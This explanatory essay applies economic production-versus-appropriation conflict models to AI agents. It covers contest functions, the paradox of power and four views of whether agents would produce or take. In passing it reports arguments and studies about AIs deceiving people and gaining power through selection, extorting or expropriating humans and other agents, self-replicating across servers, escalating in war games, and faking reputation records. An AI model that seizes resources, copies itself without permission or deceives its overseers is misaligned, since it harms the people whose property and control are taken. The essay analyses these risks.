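# How AI agents would change the economics of producing versus taking

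## The economic model of producing and taking

In production-appropriation models, each party splits its resources between producing goods and arming, either to take what others have made or to keep what it has. Economists built these models for settings where property is insecure, such as relations between states or the territory of rival gangs. Most of economics assumes instead that courts and police protect property at no cost, and that trade is the only way to get someone else's goods.

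AI agents are software systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. An agent that controls money or computers can put them to productive work or use them to try to take someone else's. The models describe this choice, but economists wrote them for people or groups of people. A software agent can run as many copies, acts far faster than a person, and does not die when it loses a fight. It may also be more patient and better able to make binding promises. Some of these differences favor secure property, where holders keep what they have and nobody spends resources on attack. Others favor predation, where a substantial share of resources goes into taking what others made or held. The equations are needed to work out the direction and size of each effect.

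"Arming" has a broad meaning here. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) defines conflict as any interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, which includes lawsuits and lobbying campaigns as well as wars. For software agents, the natural equivalents of arming are searching a rival's systems for security holes and closing the holes in one's own.

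### Where the model came from

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo developed the first model of the choice between production and appropriation in 1954. He thought it mattered for understanding economic development, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) judge in *Economics of Conflict*, the standard survey of the field, that it had no discernible impact, in sharp contrast to his econometrics. Only a few papers followed. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer singles out two of them: one by Bush and Mayer from 1974, about people who steal from one another until they reach a "natural equilibrium", and one by Skogh and Stuart from 1982, apparently the first to model both offence and defence.

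The field proper dates from the late 1980s. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that people can make a living by producing or by grabbing, and that economists had studied only producing systematically. Herschel Grossman applied the same thinking to rulers and rebels. In his 1991 model, peasant families divide their time between farming, soldiering for the ruler and rebelling (summarised in Caruso, *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*). In 1992 Stergios Skaperdas worked out when two armed parties might still cooperate, and he wrote much of the literature that followed.

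All of them assume anarchy, meaning that no higher authority enforces claims or contracts. Parties can still make deals, but they must enforce these on their own, as a last resort with whatever arms they hold.

### From arms to odds

The first ingredient is a formula that turns each side's arming into its chance of winning, called a contest success function. Write G₁ and G₂ for what the two parties spend on arms. The most common version, which Gordon Tullock introduced in work on lobbying and similar contests, is

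p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

where p₁ is party 1's probability of winning and party 2 wins the rest of the time. Only the ratio of the two arsenals matters, so economists call this the ratio form. Doubling both sides' arms changes nobody's odds.

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of conflict, or how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. Suppose one side has 60 units of arms and the other has 40. At m = 1, the stronger side wins 60% of the time. Its chance of winning falls to 55% at m = 0.5 and rises to 77% at m = 3. m can also be read as a measure of how little luck matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation by Jia (2005) in which each side's performance is its arms multiplied by a random error, and a higher m corresponds to less noise. As m goes to infinity, the larger force always wins. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the big armies and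 artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

The shape of the curve also changes at m = 1. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that when m is 1 or less, each extra unit of arms adds less to the chance of winning than the unit before. When m is above 1, each extra unit adds more at first, so a party that is behind has reason either to catch up or to give up. With m = 3, this continues until the weaker side has about 79% of its rival's arms and a one-in-three chance of winning.

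Nobody really knows what m is in any actual conflict. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, whereas economists have estimated production functions for decades. The numbers below illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### Guns and butter, step by step

Now take two identical parties, each with a total resource R. Each spends G on arms and turns the remaining R − G into goods, one for one. Everything the two of them produce is up for grabs, so the contested pot is 2R − G₁ − G₂. Party 1 therefore expects

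V₁ = p₁ × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

If both sides are risk-neutral, their expected payoffs are the same whether the winner takes the whole pot or they split it in proportion to their chances of winning. The same equation therefore covers both an open fight and an armed settlement (a peaceful division whose terms depend on what each side would get by fighting).

How much party 1 should arm depends on two effects of adding one more unit of arms. First, the extra unit raises party 1's chance of winning. When both sides hold the same amount of arms, G, that chance rises by m/(4G), and multiplying by the pot, 2(R − G), gives an expected gain of m(R − G)/(2G). Second, the extra unit takes one unit of goods out of the pot. Party 1 would have won that unit only half the time, so its expected loss is ½.

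A party goes on arming until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

m(R − G)/(2G) = ½

which rearranges to

G = mR/(m + 1)

Each party then expects half of the pot, or R/(m + 1). With R = 100 and some sample values of m, the results are these:

| Decisiveness (m) | Each party spends on arms | Each party has left to consume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 |

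At m = 1, half of everything goes into arms, and for all that spending the odds are still fifty-fifty. The culprit is the ½ on the cost side. Each party bears only half the cost of its own arms, since the other half falls on a rival who would have had an even chance at the missing goods. Note also that the formula contains no damage from fighting. The whole loss comes from preparing to fight, and it arises even if the two sides settle every time. (If fighting does destroy goods, that gives both of them a reason to settle.)

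### Why nobody disarms

If neither party had spent anything on arms, each would have kept 100 instead of 50. Both can work out that they would be better off this way, but the arrangement still can't last.

Suppose party 2 is unarmed. If party 1 is unarmed too, it gets 100. If party 1 instead builds a single unit of arms, the ratio form raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so it collects the whole pot of 199 and party 2 gets nothing. Party 2 can make the same calculation, so it won't stay unarmed either.

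A more modest treaty has the same problem. Suppose the two agents agree to hold 10 units of arms each, with m = 1. The pot is then 180 and each expects 90, far more than the 50 each expects without a treaty. But if party 2 keeps to the agreement, party 1's best reply is to build about 35 units, which gives it a 78% chance at a pot of 155, worth about 121. Party 2 is left with 35. A party that cheats alone therefore gains around 30, while the other loses 55. Whenever the rival holds fewer than 50 units, the best reply is to hold more than the rival does. The only point at which neither side can gain by changing its holdings is 50 units each, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

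Under anarchy, no court can hold party 1 to the 10 units. The result could change if the two parties could make the treaty binding, or if they expected to meet again often enough for cheating to leave them worse off later.

### A version in which peace can hold

Part of this gloomy result comes from the choice of formula. The ratio form gives an unarmed party no chance at all against a rival with a single rifle. Hirshleifer thought this a crucial flaw, because two-sided peace and one-sided surrender do both occur in the world. In his 1989 paper he proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two arsenals:

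p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and k has the same role as m. An unarmed party now keeps some chance of winning, or some share of what is contested, and the first unit of arms improves its outcome only slightly.

In Hirshleifer's worked example, two parties contest a fixed prize of 100, with k = 0.04. If neither side has any arms, one unit raises a party's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, so neither side benefits from arming and each gets 50. With a more valuable prize or a higher k, the peace fails. In another case, where one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and the second surrenders, spending nothing but still getting 6.7% of the prize.

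Using the difference form in the guns-and-butter model makes peace harder, because the pot is bigger and each side bears only half the loss in output from its own arming. With R = 100, mutual disarmament is stable only if k is 0.01 or less, which makes conflict very indecisive. At k = 0.01, a ten-unit lead in arms over an unarmed rival gives only a 52.5% chance of winning. Caruso describes a similar result in Skaperdas's 1992 model, where full cooperation needs an ineffective technology of conflict and two parties who give up similar amounts by arming. If they give up very different amounts, there can be a peace in which only one side is armed and takes the better deal.

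It isn't clear which form fits AI agents better. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He expected the difference form to fit where there are refuges, where information is poor and where the victor gets tired or distracted. Software has some features of both. A backup that the attacker never finds is a refuge in his sense, but an attacker with a stolen administrator password can take everything at once, and programs don't tire. The choice matters because the ratio form rules out from the start a peace in which neither side arms. Most later work uses the ratio form anyway, largely for convenience, since in several standard models the difference form yields no equilibrium unless the parties randomise.

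### The less productive side wins more often

So far the parties have been identical. Let them differ in how well they produce, and write β₁ and β₂ for the goods each gets from one unit of resource. The two still build arms equally well. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the ratio of their arms is then

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(m + 1))

so the worse producer holds the bigger arsenal. The reason is opportunity cost. A unit of resource that goes into arms costs a good producer a lot of goods and a bad producer very few.

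In an example with m = 1, each party has resources of R = 100, and party 1 is four times as productive as party 2. Party 1 puts about 42 into arms and party 2 puts in about 83. Together they produce 250 units of goods, and party 1 makes nearly all of them. Party 2 has a two-in-three chance of winning the goods, so it expects 167 units while party 1 expects 83. If property were secure, party 1 would have 400 units and party 2 would have 100.

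If both parties had β = 1, each would expect 50 units. Quadrupling party 1's productivity adds 150 units to their combined expected total, but party 1 gains only 33 of those and party 2 gains 117. In other cases, the more productive party can even lose. Skaperdas reports that Gonzalez (2003) found conditions under which a party that adopts a better technology for free ends up consuming less than before.

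Skaperdas gives the example of the raiders of Central Asia, who were poor producers but repeatedly conquered richer settled states from China to the Roman empires. Skaperdas also warns against taking the result too literally. If the parties' contributions to production depend on each other, the worse producer is not necessarily the stronger party, although better productivity still tends to weaken a party's position. Some rich, productive states have also been powerful, and one reason is surely that they were better at making weapons too, which the simple model excludes by assumption.

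As in the model, an AI agent's temptation to arm depends on what it would give up by arming. An agent that earns well at ordinary work would give up a lot, but one with no market for its work would give up almost nothing, so it can be tempted to arm even if it looks weak.

### The paradox of power

In this model, fighting can erase an initial gap in wealth. Suppose the parties produce equally well but party 1 starts with 140 units and party 2 with 60, again with m = 1. Both spend 50 units on arms, which is 36% of party 1's resources and 83% of party 2's. Their odds are therefore even, and each expects to end up with 50 units. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. A poorer party gets little from its own production and a lot from a share of its neighbour's, so it spends a larger fraction of its resources on fighting.

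The two parties end up with equal incomes only if their resources aren't too unequal. Caruso puts the limit at three to one when m = 1. Beyond that ratio, the poorer party spends everything it has on arms and still can't match its rival's spending, so the income gap narrows but doesn't close. With 180 units against 20, party 1 spends 43 on arms and expects an income of 94, while party 2 spends all 20 and expects 43. A nine-to-one advantage in resources therefore becomes an advantage of roughly two to one in income.

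This protection for the weak shrinks as conflict becomes more decisive. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, state that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough, and the 180-against-20 example illustrates this. Raising m to 2 makes the income ratio about five to one. At m = 3 it is nine to one, the same as the ratio of resources, so the paradox disappears. At m = 4 it is nearly fourteen to one, and the rich get relatively richer by fighting. Anyone who expects a well-resourced AI system to overwhelm the rest is assuming a high m, or a resource gap so wide that m hardly matters.

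### When anarchy breaks down

The model so far covers a single round in which each party's resource is safe and only its output is at risk. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, looked at what happens when the parties fight over the resource itself, such as land or a hunting ground. Anarchy in his sense can be a stable order in which each side holds some territory and divides its effort between working and defending it. Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2009), in *Anarchy and its breakdown*, list gold-rush miners facing claim jumpers, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals as examples.

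But the order is fragile. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum a party needs to survive.

A little algebra shows why decisiveness matters so much more here. Suppose each side devotes a fraction f of what it holds to fighting. Its arms are then f times its territory, and the arms in turn settle how much territory it holds. Put that loop into the ratio form and the division of territory comes out as

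R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m))

If party 1 fights 10% harder than party 2, it ends up with 10% more land than party 2 at m = 0.5, where the exponent is 1, and more than twice as much at m = 0.9, where the exponent is 9. The exponent grows without limit as m approaches 1. When m is 1 or more, no division is stable, because a side with a small lead wins land, uses it to support more arms, and then takes the rest.

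The second condition is easier to see in the one-round model, where each party consumes R/(m + 1). If a party with R = 100 needs 40 to survive, it survives only if m is at most 1.5. A person who falls below the minimum starves. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is being unable to pay its computing bill, which may be less final because a program can be stored and restarted later.

Hirshleifer thought two things could replace anarchy when it fails. One is hierarchy, where someone takes control and imposes order. The other is what he called amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find as they move, like fish in the open sea.

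Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, also puts the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above one, but only when each party acts as a single unit. When he modelled the parties as groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to someone else, the mix of fighting and producing stayed stable above one as well. So the reluctance of individual soldiers helps keep human anarchy stable. Copies of one AI agent with one shared goal might have no such reluctance. If so, they would be closer to Hirshleifer's unitary parties than most human armies are, and his threshold would apply to them more strongly.

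### What could differ for AI agents

The baseline model makes several assumptions that can be relaxed. For example, it treats attack and defence as the same activity, whereas a well-known variant by Grossman and Kim separates them. The table lists the assumptions most likely to change when the parties are AI agents.

| Parameter | In the baseline model | How an AI agent might differ from a person |
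|---|---|---|
| Cost of arming | One unit of resource buys one unit of arms | Once one copy has a skill, the next copy costs only computing power |
| Independent claimants (n) | Two | A thousand copies may be one claimant or a thousand, depending on whether they share a goal |
| Surviving share (φ) | 1, so fighting destroys nothing | No lives at stake, and backups can outlast a defeat |
| Discount factor (δ) | Plays no part, as there is only one round | No ageing, so perhaps more patient, unless it expects replacement soon |
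| Offence effectiveness (θ) | 1, so neither side has an edge | Finds security holes fast, which helps attackers and defenders alike |
| Ability to commit | None | Might show others its code, or lock funds in a program it cannot alter |
| Kind of prize | Goods the parties have just produced | Computing power, energy, money, and information that a thief can copy while the owner keeps it |
| Outside enforcement | None | Runs on machines that people own, in places with courts and police |

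## Four views of what AI agents would do

No published paper seems to work out how AI agents would change each parameter of a production-appropriation model. The closest is *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which uses Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle economy". In a jungle economy, everyone is ranked by strength, and the stronger of any two parties can take everything the other has. The paper adds one AI that is stronger than every human and can always put more resources to use, and in the only equilibrium the AI takes everything.

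That result follows almost directly from its premise. It corresponds to infinite decisiveness in the ratio form, where the larger force always wins. The model also has only one AI, so it can't show how AI agents would treat one another. Answering that question means combining separate literatures on cybersecurity, evolution, law and the behaviour of language models, which together offer four views. Some writers appear under more than one view because they describe possibilities without predicting which will happen.

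### Predation

The case for predation starts with the price of an attack. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) works out when attacking a defended target pays:

b(1 − p) > c

Here b is the gain from a successful attack, c is the cost of launching one, and p is the chance that the defender detects and blocks it. Attacking stops being profitable once p reaches 1 − c/b. If a successful attack is worth 1,000 and each attempt costs 100, defenders have to block 90% of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to 10, they have to block 99%, and at a cost of 1 they have to block 99.9%.

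According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), open models, rented AI services and ready-made attack kits have put AI-assisted attacks within reach of every kind of attacker. In the paper's model, attackers also have an advantage because they can aim their AI at defences a target has already deployed, so each unit the defender spends on AI protects less than it otherwise would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that extortion could become cheaper and more widespread if offence improves and defence doesn't keep up. The victims could include other AI agents, which an attacker might threaten to cut off from their resources.

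A successful attack may also be worth more to an AI agent than to a person. Someone who conquers land still has to find people to work it, whereas an agent that seizes a data centre can fill it with copies of itself. Daniel Filan raised this point on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), and thought it would make wars of conquest more tempting. His guest, Guive Assadi, replied that a data centre is much easier to wreck than land, so agents that expect to lose one could blow it up and leave the attacker with nothing.

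The speed of AI agents also matters. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later. The assistant hasn't broken into anything, but it has taken tables that would have stayed free for others because a person wouldn't have bothered to make all those phone calls.

The other half of the case concerns which agents will exist, rather than what might tempt a given agent. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. As *The selfish machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, explains, natural selection needs only three conditions: traits vary, offspring inherit them, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. AI development arguably meets all three, since developers build many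 different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any AI trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at human expense, even if the AI has no selfish motives. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

A version of the arms treaty from the baseline model gives a feel for how selection could work. Suppose some agents always hold 10 units of arms and others always hold 35, with R = 100 and m = 1. They meet in pairs, and their payoffs are these:

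| | Against a lightly armed agent | Against a heavily armed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly armed (10 units) | 90 | 34 |
| Heavily armed (35 units) | 121 | 65 |

If the pairs form at random, the heavily armed agents earn about 31 units more than the others, whatever their share of the population. If agents that earn more also multiply faster, the heavily armed kind takes over and the average payoff falls from 90 to 65, even if no agent changes its strategy.

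Selection can ruin people even if no AI attacks them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) presents an economy in which firms combine hardware with a fixed supply of electricity, and software automates the work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a related 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, in which AI can make either consumer goods or more AI. Some "mutant machines" copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers can't reliably tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. Markets operate throughout, but the resources that fed people go into copying machines.

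The weak point is the assumption that agents that gain by taking will also multiply. At present, people decide which AIs to copy and which to switch off, and most customers don't want an assistant that steals, so selection favors AIs that don't. But some buyers do want aggression. Hammond and colleagues point out that conflict-prone traits could spread if developers choose systems by how well they do relative to rivals, because one agent's loss then counts as another's gain. A trading firm or an army might choose this way. Predation therefore needs either customers who profit from taking or agents that can copy themselves without permission.

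The view also assumes that defenders use AI less effectively than attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, notes that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who doesn't. This is almost self-evident, but it suggests that cheap attacks could make predation common against poorly defended targets while well-defended ones stay secure.

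### Secure property

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving legal freedoms to AIs that have their own goals, so that they can pursue those goals openly and both they and people can gain from trade. Without legal standing, such an AI has to pursue its goals covertly, which gives it reason to deceive people and to escape. If it were free to work, an AI that wanted paperclips could get a job and buy them, and a very capable one could earn far more than a person and buy a great many. Robbery might fail, and an AI that lost its freedom as a result would also lose its future earnings. The longer an AI expects to be around, the more earnings it has to lose.

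The economic model already includes part of this, because better producers arm less in it. But they also lose much of what they make to worse producers, so being good at production makes an agent both more peaceful and a better target. Trade can protect property only if worse producers also have a reason not to take.

Guive Assadi offers one, the fear of being next. (He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, as does Barnett.) In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They have the votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. One reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everybody else would then worry about their own property and stop working and investing.

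His historical example is Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and most factories. On AXRP, he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of the decline, but few people would see the example as evidence in favor of total expropriation.

This argument has to cover humans who no longer produce anything, because Assadi expects human labour to become obsolete eventually. Filan objected that AIs that do useful work could take property from everyone who doesn't, without fearing the same treatment. Assadi answered that these AIs will themselves become outdated while still holding the property they built up, so a rule that lets the productive take from the unproductive would be bad for them too. Even the best AIs, which don't fear becoming outdated, might find that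 weaker AIs refused to work for them at the old wages once the seizures began.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, counters that two AIs could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans. Someone who watches a farmer collect a hen's eggs doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. If the distinction between AIs and humans is as obvious to the agents as the one between farmers and hens is to us, taking from humans may not alarm any of them.

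Assadi responds that this depends on how AI arrives. If many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations that also employ people, the divide between AIs and humans is only one of many possible divides, and a coalition along it is harder to form. He compares this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, who respect each other's property despite being hugely unequal. He is most worried by the case of Tasmania, where a far more powerful society arrived suddenly and shared no legal system with the people it met. He puts the chance of a sudden takeoff driven by AI software improving itself at 5–10%. A lot depends on this figure, which is his own judgement from estimates he calls extremely noisy.

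People who expect secure property sometimes add that AI agents will be able to verify one another and make binding promises. Hadfield and Koh note that, in theory, programs that read each other's source code can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But Assadi doubts that sharing code would settle much, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and his argument depends on AIs being imperfect at coordinating. AIs that could bind themselves perfectly could agree to rob outsiders and never rob each other, so none of them would have to fear being next. Better commitment could therefore make property among AIs very secure while making everyone else's less secure.

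Avoiding war does not guarantee secure property. War destroys things, so two rational parties should usually prefer a bargain. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to AI and people, and argues that bargains between them are especially likely to fail, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Even if bargaining works, the result may be only an armed settlement in which both sides keep paying for weapons. An agent strong enough to make a credible threat could live on tribute without fighting.

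### The premise fails

In both the predation view and the secure property view, AI agents operate under anarchy. On the third view, very few do. Somebody owns the machine an agent runs on and somebody pays the bill, usually in a country with courts. An agent that steals for its user exposes that user to lawsuits and prosecution, and whoever runs the agent can switch it off. The choice between producing and taking therefore belongs to the owner, who faces the same law as before.

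Hammond and colleagues list several ways existing institutions could apply to agents. Users may choose agents only for tasks that already have rules, designers may build in human oversight, and some agents will work in heavily regulated settings. Hadfield and Koh point out that voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, so an economy of AI agents large enough to be interesting probably has a legal system supporting it.

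The dispute over AI training data gives some idea of how this works. AI companies copied huge amounts of published material, and many of the people who owned it considered this taking. Some sold licences and others sued, but nothing resembling an arms race followed. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. It also cites a tally of 97 US copyright suits against AI companies.

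This precedent is only partly reassuring, because much of the copying came before the licences and the companies involved could be identified and located. Jurcys and Fenwick expect conflict and collusion among agents that negotiate over copyright, and they propose layers of supervision through legal rules, technical protocols and oversight of the whole market.

Courts can only act against someone they can identify. Hadfield and Koh point out that states had to build systems of legal identity. The Qin dynasty, for example, gave its subjects surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them. AI agents have no such system yet. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for what it does. However, few legal systems hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or control, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can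 foresee very little of what it will do. The alternative is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are, with assets that a court could seize. Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and argue that AIs need private-law rights because current law pushes AIs and humans towards conflict.

For the anarchy model to describe only a fringe, courts must be able to trace agents to someone who can pay, and owners must be able to control their agents. The agents that escape these conditions would include those that run on stolen computing power and those that work for criminals abroad. They would also include the agents of rival states, which are hard to call a fringe. No authority stands above those states, so agents that answer to a government would still operate under anarchy.

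### Dispositions decide

According to the fourth view, incentives are probably not enough to predict what AI agents would do. Two agents in the same position may behave differently because their training gave them different habits.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe. The experimenters put populations of three language models through a repeated social dilemma, in which each agent gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked. Claude agents cooperated around 80–90% of the time across generations. GPT-4 agents started near 70% and declined, while Gemini agents were volatile and often below 60%. Those models are long out of date, so the ranking has little value now, but the experiment showed that different models could produce different outcomes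 under the same rules and selection pressure.

Training can also change behaviour in unintended ways. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Nobody would have predicted this from a payoff table. It suggests that how an agent treats other people's property could depend on training unrelated to property. More hopefully, Hammond and colleagues report that simple learning agents cooperate better when their designers give them an aversion to inequality or more concern for future rewards.

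But AI agents won't necessarily have cooperative habits. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 war-game study by Rivera and others, in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available. Text written by people often expresses vengefulness and the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Who meets whom matters as well as what each agent is like. Go back to the lightly and heavily armed agents, and suppose now that in a fraction r of meetings an agent's partner is of its own kind, while the rest of the meetings are random. The heavily armed agents' lead is then roughly

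30.6 − 55.6r

which turns negative once r passes about 0.55. Above that level the lightly armed agents do better, because they mostly collect 90 from one another while the heavily armed mostly collect 65. The same two types, with the same payoffs, give the opposite result.

Agents could sort themselves this way if they could see one another's records and refuse to deal with known takers. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may be able to erase or fake such records. They cite a result by Pei that when players can tamper with their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but sometimes survives among those with medium-length lives. This result counts against the hope that long-lived AI agents will protect their reputations.

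Another reason copies of one model might cooperate, even in a single encounter, is that an agent may reason that a near-duplicate will probably make the same choice it does. Such encounters would be common if a few models ran most agents. It is unclear whether agents reason this way outside a prompt about the prisoner's dilemma.

The problem with this view is that incentives help shape dispositions. Hadfield and Koh discuss a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and then let the agents bargain. It often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are, and an AI agent's preferences are much easier to set than a human's. But if everyone picks a stubborn agent, the agents fail to reach deals that would have helped both sides. A disposition to respect property could erode in the same way, with each owner making their agent slightly more grasping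 than the others. So dispositions can decide the outcome only if developers can instil them reliably and competition leaves them in place.

### Questions of fact that separate the views

Most of this disagreement is about facts, though some is about values or definitions. The first facts to establish are how much a successful attack brings in relative to the cost of an attempt, and what share of attempts defenders block. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt and defenders block 99% of attempts, attackers still bring in ten times what they spend on average, before any punishment. These figures will differ between a bank and a small firm with old software, so a single figure for "cyber defence" won't settle much.

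Selection also depends on who copies the agents. As long as people decide which agents to run, customers and developers select the ones they want. Agents that could earn money, rent servers and start their own copies would face harsher selection, and Hendrycks's argument would apply to them much more strongly.

Assadi's fear of being next would restrain AIs from taking only if there are many independent AIs that can't fully trust one another. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear, and a coalition that can bind its members would have little more reason than a single dominant AI would to leave outsiders alone.

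Barnett's argument depends on whether agents can keep what they earn. An agent whose wages all go to its owner has no savings to lose by stealing, though its owner may have plenty. The third view covers most agents if courts can find those owners and make them pay, but few if courts usually can't.

Experimenters could test the claim about dispositions fairly directly. They could raise the reward for taking while keeping the model fixed, then swap the model while keeping the reward fixed, and see which change affects behaviour more. It would be harder to run the experiment for long enough, with owners free to retrain their agents between rounds, to see whether well-behaved agents stay well-behaved.

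## When attackers can be copied

Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, but running the copy is a separate and larger expense. A developer that wants another thousand agents can copy a file, while a state that wants another thousand soldiers has to recruit, train and feed them. Much of the worry about predation comes from this difference. If fighters cost almost nothing to run as well as to copy, anyone could raise an army and nobody's property would be safe.

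### What a copy costs

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could copy themselves from one server to another. The largest model they copied took up about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. It needed two high-end AI processors to run, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Smaller models ran on a single processor at $1 to $2 an hour. Running a thousand copies of a small model would therefore cost $9 million to $18 million a year.

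The cost of running a large group of stronger agents is also roughly known. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first of them started. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that company representatives put the cost of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million.

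OpenAI used 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices them at the public rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and gets the same $15 million. The Navier–Stokes work alone comes to about $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so its actual costs may have been quite different.

Copying saves a lot on training, because a human army has to pay to train every recruit, while a model can be trained once and then copied. If teaching a model a new way of attacking costs $1 million and the model is copied 10,000 times, training costs $100 per copy, compared with $650 to run each copy for under four days.

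Hardware limits how many copies of an agent can run. OpenAI's agents began on several problems, and when one group solved a simpler problem related to Navier–Stokes, the company moved agents off the other problems to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. It could have made more copies of the model, but its processors were limited. An agent that attacks uses computing power that could have run one that produces. This is the same trade-off as in the guns-and-butter model, with R now standing for computing power. The exception is a machine that would otherwise sit idle, since an attack there gives up almost no production.

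### Cheaper arms for everyone

Suppose that copying lets each unit of resource buy K units of arms instead of one, for both sides. In the ratio form, party 1's chance of winning becomes

p₁ = (KG₁)^m / ((KG₁)^m + (KG₂)^m)

and K^m cancels from top and bottom. Nothing in either party's calculation has changed, so each still spends mR/(m + 1). There are simply K times as many attackers facing K times as many defenders. If copying also makes both sides K times as productive, they consume K times as much and still spend the same share on arms.

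This result looks milder than the one from the attack threshold b(1 − p) > c because defenders here get the same cost reduction as attackers and use it, whereas in the threshold case only attacks became cheaper.

The difference form gives another answer. The gap between the two arsenals is now K(G₁ − G₂), so

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(kK(G₂ − G₁)))

and K does exactly what a higher k would do: cheaper arms act like a more decisive contest. When the sides are level, one more unit of resource spent on arms raises a party's chance by kK/4. With a pot of 2(R − G), that is worth kK(R − G)/2, and it costs the usual ½. Setting the two equal gives

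G = R − 1/(kK)

or zero if that number is negative. Take R = 100 and k = 0.005, so that at first neither side arms and each keeps 100. If arms become twice as cheap, peace just survives. At four times as cheap, each side spends 50 on arms, and at ten times it spends 80 and has 20 left.

Easy copying can destroy a peace that existed because conflict was indecisive. It would do the most harm in any parts of the digital world that have refuges and poor information, the conditions that suit the difference form.

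### Cheaper arms for one side

Now give the advantage to party 1 alone, perhaps because it has a better model and the other side can't get hold of it. Each unit it spends counts as K units of arms:

p₁ = (KG₁)^m / ((KG₁)^m + G₂^m)

Write S for the contested pot, 2R − G₁ − G₂. One more unit of spending raises party 1's chance by m·p₁·p₂/G₁, which is worth S times as much, and costs it p₁ in lost goods. Setting gain equal to cost, and doing the same for party 2, gives

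G₁ = m·p₂·S and G₂ = m·p₁·S

Since p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, total spending is mS, which works out at 2mR/(m + 1). That is the same total as when the parties were equal. Dividing one equation by the other gives G₁/G₂ = p₂/p₁, and putting this back into the contest formula gives party 1's odds:

p₁/p₂ = K^(m/(m + 1))

With K = 100, m = 1 and R = 100 each, the stronger side spends about 9 on arms and the weaker side about 91. The stronger side wins 91% of the time, which is odds of ten to one. Its hundredfold advantage shrinks to a tenfold one because it uses most of the advantage to spend less on arms, while the weaker side spends nearly everything it has.

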